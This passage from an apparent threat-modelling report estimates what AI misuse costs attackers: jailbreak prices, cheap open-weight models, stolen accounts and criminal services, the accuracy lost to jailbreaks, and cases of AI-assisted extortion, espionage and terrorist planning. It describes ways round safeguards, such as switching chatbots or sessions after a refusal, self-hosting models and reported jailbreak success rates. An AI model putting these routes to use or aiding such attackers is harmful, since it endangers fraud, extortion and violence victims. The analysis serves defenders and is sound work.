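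Klara's $2,800 doesn't cover the $16,120 tool, so the table applies only if she rents it or gets a copy. A group that builds its own and also pays for the jailbreak spends $16,820 on set-up. Its total cost is $17,220 to reach 10,000 people and $17,620 to reach 20,000. Doubling the targets raises the total by about 2%, so the attack counts as scalable even though every email is tailored. The emails cost more than the set-up only beyond about 420,000 targets.

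Klara reaches more people than Carl but may not earn more. If 10% of her 70,000 targets click, she gets 7,000 clicks. In the Storm spam campaign, one visitor in 376 tried to buy something. At that rate, Klara makes about 19 sales and loses about $900. At the 2.35% conversion rate that Heiding and colleagues assume, she makes about 165 sales and takes in $16,500. Tailoring is now so cheap that her profit depends mostly on what happens after the click, which none of the phishing trials measured.

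### Rarely used software and tailored blackmail

Phishing is only one way to profit from tailoring attacks cheaply. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that attackers have so far had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target (depth) and using the same crude attack on millions (breadth). They expect AI to make attacks both deep and broad, and they tested several examples.

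The first concerned software too obscure for anyone to have checked it. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and asked it to find security flaws. The model reported 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them severe. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per severe flaw.

Carlini and colleagues considered this too expensive to be worthwhile for an attacker, since companies with millions of users pay only about $500 on average for a report of the same kind of flaw. But $90 spread over 1,000 users is 9 cents each, which doesn't seem prohibitive. Checking the reports probably cost more than running the model, but they didn't estimate that cost. If an expert at $100 an hour needed half an hour for each report, checking all 54 would cost $2,700, ten times as much as the model. Each severe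 flaw would then cost $990 to find and check, not including the cost of writing code to exploit it.

The blackmail test used half a million real emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each employee's messages and worked out, with no hint of what to look for, that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Ordinary ransomware locks a victim's files and demands the same kind of payment from everybody, but a model that reads the files could find whatever each victim would pay most to keep secret.

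Reading everything with that model would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee, and the attacker would have to recover the whole sum from the one affair. Searching for passwords with less capable models cost only $60 to $100 and found about twice as many as a conventional tool that cost $1.50, so the search would pay if each password were worth more than 40 cents.

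Searching images was a poor investment. A model searched a million images from the web and found 12 with sensitive financial information. At about a cent per image, each find cost over $800.

AI can also carry out part of the theft. In another test, Claude operated a bank's website from inside a logged-in account and filled in a $500 transfer, at a cost of about $3. The real bank asks the customer for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient, so using Claude lowered the cost of operating the website but not the cost of getting past that confirmation.

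Carlini and colleagues concluded that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely but would become practical as prices fell. They had already seen a small model beat the original GPT-4 at finding passwords, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. If a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet now costs a tenth as much, the blackmail search costs $300, or $2 per employee. A threat modeller can redo this calculation with current prices in a few minutes.

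For the browser extensions, new abilities matter more than lower prices. A tenfold price cut would save $243 of the $270, while a model that checked its own reports would save the assumed $2,700. The models Carlini and colleagues tried in 2025 couldn't write a working demonstration of a flaw. By mid-2026, even models much weaker than Claude Fable 5 could, as Anthropic found when it investigated that model's jailbreak. So part of the work that needed an expert in 2025 no longer does.

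A finished attack still costs more than using the model that helped with it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that many reported flaws have no value to an attacker, and that a reliable attack may have to combine several. The same tools also help defenders find and repair flaws, though defenders may be slowest where software is most obscure. Carlini and colleagues reported every flaw they confirmed, but only one developer replied.

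### The work that still needs people

The strongest reason to doubt these forecasts is that attackers who can send messages cheaply still need a way to collect the money. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews research on cybercrime and repeatedly finds that accounts, web traffic and hijacked computers are cheap and easy to get more of, while ways to cash out are scarce. Cashing out depends on banks and identity checks, and attackers are slow to find new ways to do it. Most purchases from spam, for example, went through a handful of banks, which spammers found much harder to replace than websites.

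If a gang has only enough money mules for 20 payments a month, AI that brings in 165 victims instead of 19 adds only one payment. But the gang can now choose which victims to steal from. Suppose half of the 165 have $1,000 to steal and half have $100. The gang would steal about $11,000 from 20 victims picked at random, but $20,000 from the 20 richest. AI can therefore nearly double the damage even when a shortage of mules limits the number of victims.

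Romance scams show how such work divides between people and machines. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims forced to take part. The scammers befriend strangers by text message, win their trust over weeks and steer them into fake investments. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and chatting with them. The other 13% managed the operation, took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology.

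Chatting looks easy to automate. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human 18%. The two sides recommended different apps, which makes the comparison less exact. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might well have done better.

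Even so, the compounds hadn't automated whole conversations by 2025. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Every insider asked about AI said that scammers used it daily, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages that a person then sent. A threat modeller shouldn't assume a US minimum wage when the attacker pays its workers almost nothing.

If models did become cheaper, automating all the chat could cut staff per victim by 87%, so the same number of people could handle almost eight times as many victims. The real gain would be smaller, because the gang would need more of the specialists who take the money, and they presumably cost more than forced labourers. Insiders consistently said that this final stage was too important to automate.

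Cashing out is harder for some criminals than for others. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that, over four years, criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams. A syndicate with access to those channels may have plenty of room to launder more, while a newcomer with the same AI tools may have nowhere to send the money.

How much the victim can pay limits what extortion can earn. A company with $100,000 to spare can't pay $1 million, whatever the attacker has stolen. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts considered ransomware attacks on companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. They largely agreed that the size of a ransom depends much more on the company's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's skill. This partly conflicts with Carlini and colleagues,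 who expect AI to raise payments by finding better material for blackmail, though some of the experts also thought that better use of stolen data would help.

Attackers can hire people for some of the remaining work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a marketplace where AI agents pay people to do tasks in the physical world. The jobs included opening accounts, scouting locations and impersonating others, at a median cost of under $25. Some of these workers may not know they are helping with a crime. Cashing out probably costs more, because a money mule whose bank account has to survive a fraud investigation is harder to recruit than an unwitting worker.

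A jailbroken model can explain a procedure for making a biological or chemical weapon, but somebody still has to obtain the materials, carry out the laboratory work and recognise when it has gone wrong. An attacker who wants a single weapon also gains nothing from tailoring messages to 70,000 people. For such an attacker, the threat model should estimate the time, equipment and skill still needed after the jailbroken model has helped.

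### Finding the step that sets the limit

A threat modeller can find the bottleneck by estimating how much each step can handle, then doubling the capacity of one step at a time to see which change produces more victims. Suppose a gang sends 90,000 emails a month and 10% of recipients click. Its staff can follow up 2,000 of those 9,000 clicks, which leads to 47 people willing to pay, but it only has enough money mules for 20 payments.

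Doubling the emails or the staff adds no victims, but doubling the mules adds 20. With three times as many mules, the gang reaches 47 victims and the staff become the limit. Automating the follow-up becomes worthwhile only at that point. If AI did all of the follow-up, the 9,000 clicks would produce about 210 people willing to pay, and the mules would again be the limit.

The modeller can also test how far costs must rise to wipe out the profit. Suppose 10% of recipients click, 2.35% of those who click become victims, each victim brings in $136, and each email costs 4 cents. The attack stops being profitable if the cost per email rises to 32 cents, or if cashing out costs more than $119 per victim. The modeller can then ask which of those changes is more likely, or easier for a defender to bring about.

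Outsiders rarely know a gang's capacity, but they can infer some of it from prices and recruitment. If stolen passwords get cheaper while money mules demand a larger cut, criminals have more access than they can turn into money. If scam compounds keep recruiting people to chat with victims, conversation is still a major cost for them. A sudden fall in recruitment without a fall in the number of victims would suggest that AI had taken over the work.

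Organisations can also collect better data on their own staff. In *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, Townsend (2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated phishing attacks. He argues that organisations should count how many people give away their passwords and how many report the email, as well as how many click. The number of passwords given away is a closer measure of the attacker's income than the number of clicks, and early reports let the organisation block an account before the attacker uses it.

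## Finding the cheapest model that would serve the attacker

An attacker's cost is the cost of the cheapest way to get good enough answers from any model. A phisher who needs 70,000 tailored emails, for example, doesn't care which model writes them. If one model costs $700 to jailbreak and another will write the same emails without a jailbreak, a threat modeller who uses the $700 figure will overestimate the phisher's costs.

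### The lowest total cost

Suppose an attacker needs N useful answers. For a given model, let F be the discovery cost plus any other set-up cost, c the cost per use, u the share of answers good enough for the task, and k the cost of the work that a bad answer wastes. One useful answer takes 1/u requests on average, so the total is

F + N·(c + k·(1 − u))/u

The attacker's price is the lowest total across the models that can do the task. The table uses invented inputs and an N of 1,000.

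| Source of answers | Set-up | Cost per request | Useful answers | Total if bad answers cost nothing | Total if each bad answer costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-protected commercial model | $700 | $0.42 | 80% | $1,225 | $3,725 |
| Weakly protected commercial model | $200 | $0.10 | 70% | $343 | $4,629 |
| Open-weight model | $50 | $0.05 | 60% | $133 | $6,800 |
| Criminal service, one month | $100 | none | 50% | $100 | $10,100 |

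When bad answers cost the attacker nothing, the criminal service is the cheapest option. The developer of the well-protected model could then make jailbreaking it a hundred times more expensive without changing what the attacker pays. Phishing is close to this case, since most people ignore a clumsy email.

When each bad answer wastes $10 of work, the ranking reverses and paying for the jailbreak becomes the cheaper option. Software attacks and laboratory work are closer to this case, because a wrong instruction can waste days. At $10 per bad answer, the developer can raise the attacker's cost by up to $904 before the attacker switches to the weakly protected model.

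### Less protected commercial models

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes what happens after a model refuses an attacker as a race. The attacker tries one model after another until they give up, attract the attention of security staff or find a model weak enough to break. The post gives no data on how often each outcome occurs.

FAR.AI's price estimates show that one developer can do little alone to raise an attacker's costs. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while the estimate for the other two models was more than $14,000. If SpaceXAI had made Grok 4.5 as hard to break as Claude Fable 5, an attacker choosing among the four could have switched to Gemini and still paid under $300. The price would have passed $14,000 only if Google DeepMind had then done the same for Gemini. Even then, an attacker who could use an open-weight model would avoid the increase.

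### Open-weight models as a ceiling on price

An attacker can run an open-weight model on their own or rented machines. The developer can't ban that user, monitor the requests or fix copies that people have already downloaded, so the attacker never has to pay to replace banned accounts, and a jailbreak that works on a copy will keep working. Once an open-weight model can do a task well enough, the attacker need not pay more than the cost of running it, however well other developers protect their models.

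These models do have some safeguards. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models tested. CAISI notes that anyone who hosts the model can get around its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks.

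Z.ai said it had added request screening, monitoring and refusal training to its next model, GLM-5.3, as the journalists Baptista and Chen reported in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past these safeguards 64 to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But the exact percentage matters little if attackers can defeat the safeguards by hosting the model themselves.

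Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while in another pair Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker paying these advertised prices would choose the open-weight model even if Anthropic removed every safeguard.

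### How far open-weight models trail

The ceiling applies only to tasks that open-weight models can do, so a threat modeller needs to know how far they lag behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a general index and measured how much earlier a public closed model had first reached it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for hacking. Epoch AI, the research group where Barry works, also tracks the average gap in overall ability.

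| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | Overall | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 3 |

A reasonable estimate of the gap in late 2026 is about three months for general ability and four to seven months for hacking. Barry's figure predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so the gap in hacking may have narrowed since. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities, so a threat model for biological weapons needs a separate measurement of the gap.

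The gap also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later, on December 3. A new ability may therefore stay exclusive to closed models for longer than the lag at an open model's release suggests.

It's unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's figures for hacking have fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's average for overall ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

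Attackers without access to data-centre chips have to wait longer for a capable model they can run. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the best models of up to a year earlier. An attacker who doesn't want to wait can rent larger machines, though the rental company might notice.

### Stolen accounts and criminal services

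An attacker using a stolen account doesn't pay its usage fees, which can make an expensive closed model cheaper than an open-weight one. If a stolen account costs $20 and handles 50 hacking tasks before its owner or the provider notices, the attacker pays 40 cents per task for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

Resold access can have a similar effect when the seller relies on free cloud credits, as the one The Hacker News described did. But the safeguards on a stolen or resold account still work, so the buyer also needs a jailbreak. The buyer may also have to trust a criminal who can read every request.

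Some criminal services include the jailbreak or run a model that doesn't need one. Group-IB found prices of $30 to $200 a month, so an unskilled attacker needn't pay more than that, provided the service works and can handle the task. A $100 monthly subscription costs the same as one hour of the expert's time in the earlier examples. Even someone who could set up an open-weight model might pay that to save time.

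A seller's costs depend on which model is behind the service. A seller who relies on a commercial model has to replace each jailbreak the provider blocks and charge enough to cover that work, an expense that open-weight models avoid. Customers have reason to pay the higher price only if they need the stronger model, and they may have no way to check which model they're getting.

### The jailbreak tax

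A jailbroken model may answer a question and get it wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy is lost. Bomb instructions are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers. They then jailbroke the models and marked the results. The jailbreak tax is

(normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

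where the jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model agreed to answer.

The tax varied widely across eight attacks. The worst one reduced the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on school maths problems by 91%, which would take it from its normal 94% to about 8%. The largest drop in the study was 92%, but some attacks barely reduced accuracy.

An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. Some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time but reduced its accuracy on those questions by up to 26%. The tax was about as high in larger models.

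More recent models lose much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. They asked each question in ten ways and kept the results of the most successful one, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost only 7.7%. Many jailbreaks disguise the question, and the weaker models often failed to decipher it.

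The 7.7% average loss in ability includes many jailbreaks that Anthropic's classifiers now block, so it doesn't measure what a real attacker would lose. Some complex attacks got past the classifiers 52 to 92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Attacks found by an automated search got through 92 to 100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's ability by only about 2%. An attacker who can't run that search may have to accept worse answers.

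The loss also depends on the task. Across all the models, it averaged 12% on questions that mostly test recall and 21.8% on those that need the most reasoning. In a preliminary test of a task with many steps, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks reducing performance when arguing that a model is safe. They studied only Claude models, but the 2% figure shows that a strong model can keep nearly all its ability when jailbroken.

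The tax can decide whether a jailbroken closed model is better than an open-weight one. CAISI used a test called ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% with its outer safeguards off, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Opus 4.8 is no longer ahead if the jailbreak tax exceeds

1 − 21.4/38.1 ≈ 44%

A 40% jailbreak tax would leave Opus 4.8 barely ahead, at 22.9%, while a 2% tax would leave it at 37.3%. CAISI scored Kimi K3, another open-weight model, at 32%, so a tax of only 16% would erase Opus 4.8's lead over it. Removing an open-weight model's refusals may reduce its accuracy very little, since Nikolić and colleagues found that retraining a model to stop refusing largely preserved its accuracy.

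### When only a protected model is good enough

Strong safeguards determine the attacker's cost when no unprotected model can do the task. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reported that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and withheld it from commercial release. Only selected defenders could use it. Fasano and colleagues call it the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish on its own. Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, and it scored 57.2% on ExploitBench.

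Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the lead ended when those two weeks were up, on August 28, it lasted 143 days, or 4.7 months.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes before they reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows that GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each.

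Suppose a human expert would have needed 100 hours for the same attack, at $100 an hour, or $10,000 in total. An attacker with $20,000 could have paid for two attacks before August 28, and for 20 afterwards at $1,000 each. Keeping Mythos Preview away from attackers raised the price of an attack by up to $9,000 for the 143 days before that date. Since then, an attack would cost $1,000 even if jailbreaking Anthropic's best model cost $1 million.

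The real difference was probably smaller, because another strong model, GPT-5.5, came out the same month and scored 40.7% on ExploitBench. The UK institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would have cost $600 at the same hourly rate. Withholding Mythos Preview could keep the price high only for attacks that GPT-5.5 couldn't carry out.

For the hardest attacks, the lead may also have lasted longer than 143 days. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 at finding known flaws, but *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes it as only approaching Mythos Preview at building attacks. If Barry counted the 143 days back from GLM-5.3's release, the model's overall hacking ability matched that of the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

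### Moving misuse elsewhere or buying time

One reading of this evidence, that safeguards only move misuse elsewhere, fits tasks that open-weight models already do well, such as writing phishing emails. Stronger safeguards on the newest closed model won't raise the price of those tasks, but they will block more honest users. The list of such tasks only gets longer, because nobody can recall a downloaded model.

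The other reading is that safeguards give defenders time. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and those with access to Mythos Preview used theirs to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Suppose they knew of 10,000 flaws from the start and could repair 1,500 a month. A lead of 4.7 months would leave about 2,950 unrepaired, while a three-month lead would leave 5,500 and a seven-month lead would leave none.

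A fix protects people only once they install it. The Firefox attacks worked because Mozilla's published fixes revealed the flaws before users had the update. If defenders publish thousands of fixes just as a capable open-weight model arrives, slow updates could cancel much of the benefit of their lead.

Critics of restricted access argue that it leaves out many defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai wants advanced tools to reach small security teams and open-source developers. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In the same article, Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If so, giving both sides the same model on the same day favours the attackers. But delaying wider release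 helps a hospital without access to the restricted model only if its software suppliers use the time to fix their products.

Both readings can be right about different tasks, so a threat modeller should check whether the best open-weight model can already do each one. If it can, the cost of running that model is the most the attacker has to pay. If it can't, the lag shows roughly when the higher price will end. For example, if a hacking ability first appears in a closed model in December 2026 and the lag is four to seven months, the threat modeller should assume that an open-weight model will have it between April and July 2027. Until then, the price depends on the cheapest protected model that has the ability, including any that attackers can reach through stolen accounts.

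## Which attackers are stopped at which price

The cheapest model that can do the job sets the price of misuse, but whether that price stops an attacker depends on who the attacker is. A $700 jailbreak is far too expensive for someone who wants a single fake photograph but negligible for an intelligence agency.

An attacker who wants money makes a profit as long as

N·(g − c) − F > 0

where N is the number of targets, g the average gain per target (counting the many who pay nothing), c everything the attacker spends on each target, and F the one-off costs, including the discovery cost. A defender can make the attack unprofitable by raising c above g, which works however many targets there are. The alternative is to raise F until

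F > N·(g − c)

A high discovery cost therefore does little against someone with 50,000 targets, or someone with ten targets who might each pay a fortune.

The table sorts attackers on this basis. The sums are rough guesses, and the last two rows need a different test because those attackers aren't seeking profit.

| Attacker | Can spend | Skill | Targets | Does a high discovery cost stop them? | Does a high cost per use stop them? |
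|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | Tens of dollars | Little | One or a few | Yes, unless someone shares a jailbreak | Rarely, as they need few requests |
| Mass fraudsters | Thousands | Some | Tens of thousands | Rarely | Yes, if no unprotected model will do |
| Extortion groups | Tens of thousands or more | High, or hired | Tens | No | No |
| States | Millions | High | Tens or hundreds | No | No, though they may fear exposure |
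| People who want mass harm | From savings to a group's funds | Varies widely | Often one | Some of them | Only through the risk of arrest |

### Casual users and mass fraudsters

Someone willing to pay $20 for a fake intimate image of a former partner can afford 12 minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour. If finding a jailbreak costs a few hundred dollars, this person is stopped unless somebody else has already found one and gives it away.

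Free jailbreaks are of limited help to attackers because they don't last. Researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde studied how people on underground forums use AI and found that most jailbreaks stopped working after short bursts, according to Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime*. Casual users can't repair a broken jailbreak, so developers can keep them out by patching quickly, even when jailbreaks are free. A ban may also set them back by more than the price of a new account, since many have only one account and don't know where to buy another.

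A mass fraudster can afford to pay far more for a jailbreak. In the earlier phishing example, each email earned about 32 cents and cost 4 cents, a margin of 28 cents. Someone sending 50,000 emails could therefore pay up to $14,000 before losing money. Account bans that added 40 cents to the cost of each email would make a campaign of any size unprofitable. But open-weight models can already write phishing emails, so in practice neither cost stops this attacker.

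The forum study fits this pattern. AI use clustered in cheap, high-volume schemes such as romance scams, networks of fake social media accounts, and spam pages written to rank well in search engines. Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026) reports that many forum members lacked the skill or resources to do much more, and that AI coding tools helped skilled users most. The study drew on more than 100 million posts, but it may miss competent gangs, which have little reason to discuss their methods on a forum. It also came out in May 2026, before attacks rose that autumn.

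### Extortion groups

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its AI coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. This work would normally take a team. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

Suppose one victim in ten pays $100,000, so that the average gain is $10,000 per target, and that other costs come to $1,000 per target. With 17 targets, the attacker could spend up to

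17 × ($10,000 − $1,000) = $153,000

on a jailbreak and still break even. FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 for breaking the best-defended models would use up less than a tenth of that.

Account bans wouldn't stop the extortionist either. If each attack takes 500 requests and the provider bans a $20 account after every 50, replacing accounts adds $200 per target. The provider would have to ban accounts after nearly every request to eliminate the $9,000 margin. An extortionist is more likely to give up because victims refuse to pay, or because the developer catches the attack in progress.

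AI also reduces the effort of finding a way into a target. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker picked the victim and told an AI agent to find an entry point, without saying where to look or how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. The account comes from Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, a security company that sells protection against such attacks. An attacker who can test a target in 90 minutes of machine time needs much less confidence that the attack will be profitable.

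### States

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. AI did 80 to 90% of the work of breaking in, according to SecureWorld's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

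Thirty targets is a small number for an automated attack, which suggests that the group chose them for their value. Automation mattered because it saved skilled labour. Suppose breaking into one organisation takes 200 expert hours by hand, and automating 80 to 90% of the work saves the same share of those hours. The experts then spend 20 to 40 hours per target, and the same team can handle five to ten times as many.

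The savings also limit what a jailbreak is worth to a state, even though stolen secrets have no market price. For 30 targets at $100 an hour, automation saves $480,000 to $540,000. A cost-conscious agency would pay up to that amount to get past the safeguards. If a jailbreak cost more, the agency would go back to working by hand. Safeguards could therefore reduce the number of organisations it attacked but not protect the ones it wanted most.

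A state may worry more about exposure than about price. An agency that uses a commercial model sends its requests through the developer's computers, and in this case Anthropic noticed the operation, shut it down and made it public. Running an open-weight model avoids that risk. As open-weight models improve, states will have less reason to use a model that a foreign company can monitor.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

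In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 24, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Security testers originally built these tools to find weaknesses before criminals did.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks to the frameworks combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Making the best commercial models harder to jailbreak would therefore have done little to stop the attacks that relied on open-weight models. Loui adds that many groups use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and that an attacker can just start a new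 session if a model refuses.

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited only known weaknesses and gained no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. They worked faster, searched more thoroughly and paid less. This fits a fall in the cost per target better than a fall in the skill needed for the hardest attacks. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in the agency's annual review, similarly forecasts that attackers' goals will stay much the same while their speed and scale increase.

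Defenders can't tell what kind of attacker they face from the tools alone. Artex, the framework that worried the NCSC most, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. A threat modeller who finds traces of Artex still has to work out from the choice of victim whether the attacker wants money.

The size of the rise is less clear. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that earlier in November, officials still thought the flood of newly discovered software flaws had not led to a matching rise in exploitation. This may be compatible with the rise, because attackers who exploit old flaws don't need the new ones.

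Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is an increase from about 10 reports a day to about 52.

But reports can rise much faster than attacks. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November 13 attack on KARTE, an information distribution service that many businesses use, which led to data breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each of those companies filed a report, this one attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 the regulator received between April 1 and October 16. Companies also have to report within three to five days of discovering a breach, so some of October's reports may concern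 older breaches that firms found once they started looking.

No one knows how many of the Japanese attacks involved AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports only that AI is thought to have helped with many of them. The sudden increase is consistent with cheap automated attacks, but the reports alone don't rule out other causes, such as a few large attacks on shared suppliers.

The attack on KARTE doesn't fit neatly into either of Herley's categories. The attackers may have put a lot of effort into one company, as in a targeted attack, but through it they reached thousands of others. If the attack cost $100,000, it cost about $45 for each company affected. The MM Research Institute found in a survey that such attacks are becoming more common. Providers of cloud services to businesses accounted for 52 of the 237 breaches it counted in November, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. A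 small company that isn't worth attacking on its own can still lose its data because it shares a supplier with thousands of others.

### What records of misuse leave out

A developer can only detect misuse of its own models, and it misses attackers whose requests look innocent. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own hardware don't appear in any developer's records. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and those who used closely monitored models. The NCSC's evidence has a similar bias, because current frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous activity on a victim's network. The agency warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

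Records also leave out the people whom safeguards stopped. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, 900 give up when it refuses, and the developer later catches ten of the remaining 100. The safeguards stopped 90% of those who tried, but someone who read only about the ten who were caught might conclude that safeguards don't stop anyone. The espionage and extortion cases show that about $700 is too little to deter a state or an extortionist, but they can't show how many casual users gave up.

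A rise in recorded cases can also mean a developer has started looking harder. To tell the difference, a threat modeller needs to know how much use the developer checked and how that changed over time. Finding 100 cases in a million conversations indicates a higher rate of misuse than finding 200 in ten million, provided the developer chose both sets of conversations the same way.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

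The profit condition can't predict what someone who wants to kill as many people as possible will do, because that person has no revenue to compare with the cost. Herley leaves open which targets are most at risk from attackers who aren't after money.

For these attackers, a threat model can use a budget instead:

C ≤ B

Here C is what the attack costs and B is the most the attacker can or will spend. Money, working time and the risk of arrest each need a separate limit, because extra money doesn't always make up for a lack of time. A fraudster may switch to another scheme when profits fall by a third. Raising C has no effect on a committed attacker until it exceeds B, at which point it stops them completely. With a budget of $5,000, such an attacker will pay $700 for a jailbreak as readily as $70, but can't pay $14,200.

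An attacker with several affordable options will presumably choose the one most likely to succeed. A jailbreak is worth having only if it improves on what the attacker could get from textbooks, experienced accomplices or an open-weight model.

The best-documented case is Boko Haram in Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They described using AI to plan attacks, get help with weapons, protect their security and review past missions. "Trial and error can kill you," one former fighter told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." The fighter saw a real benefit, but it has no price that can be compared with the cost of a jailbreak.

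eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that Juelich found the group had set up dedicated AI units and organised training in how to use chatbots. ISIS, to which one faction belongs, has reportedly taught people to get past safeguards since 2023, and it trained Boko Haram commanders. With training, the organisation can find a way past safeguards once and teach it to members, who would otherwise each have to find their own. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* lists six chatbots that the group used. If one refused a request, a member could try another.

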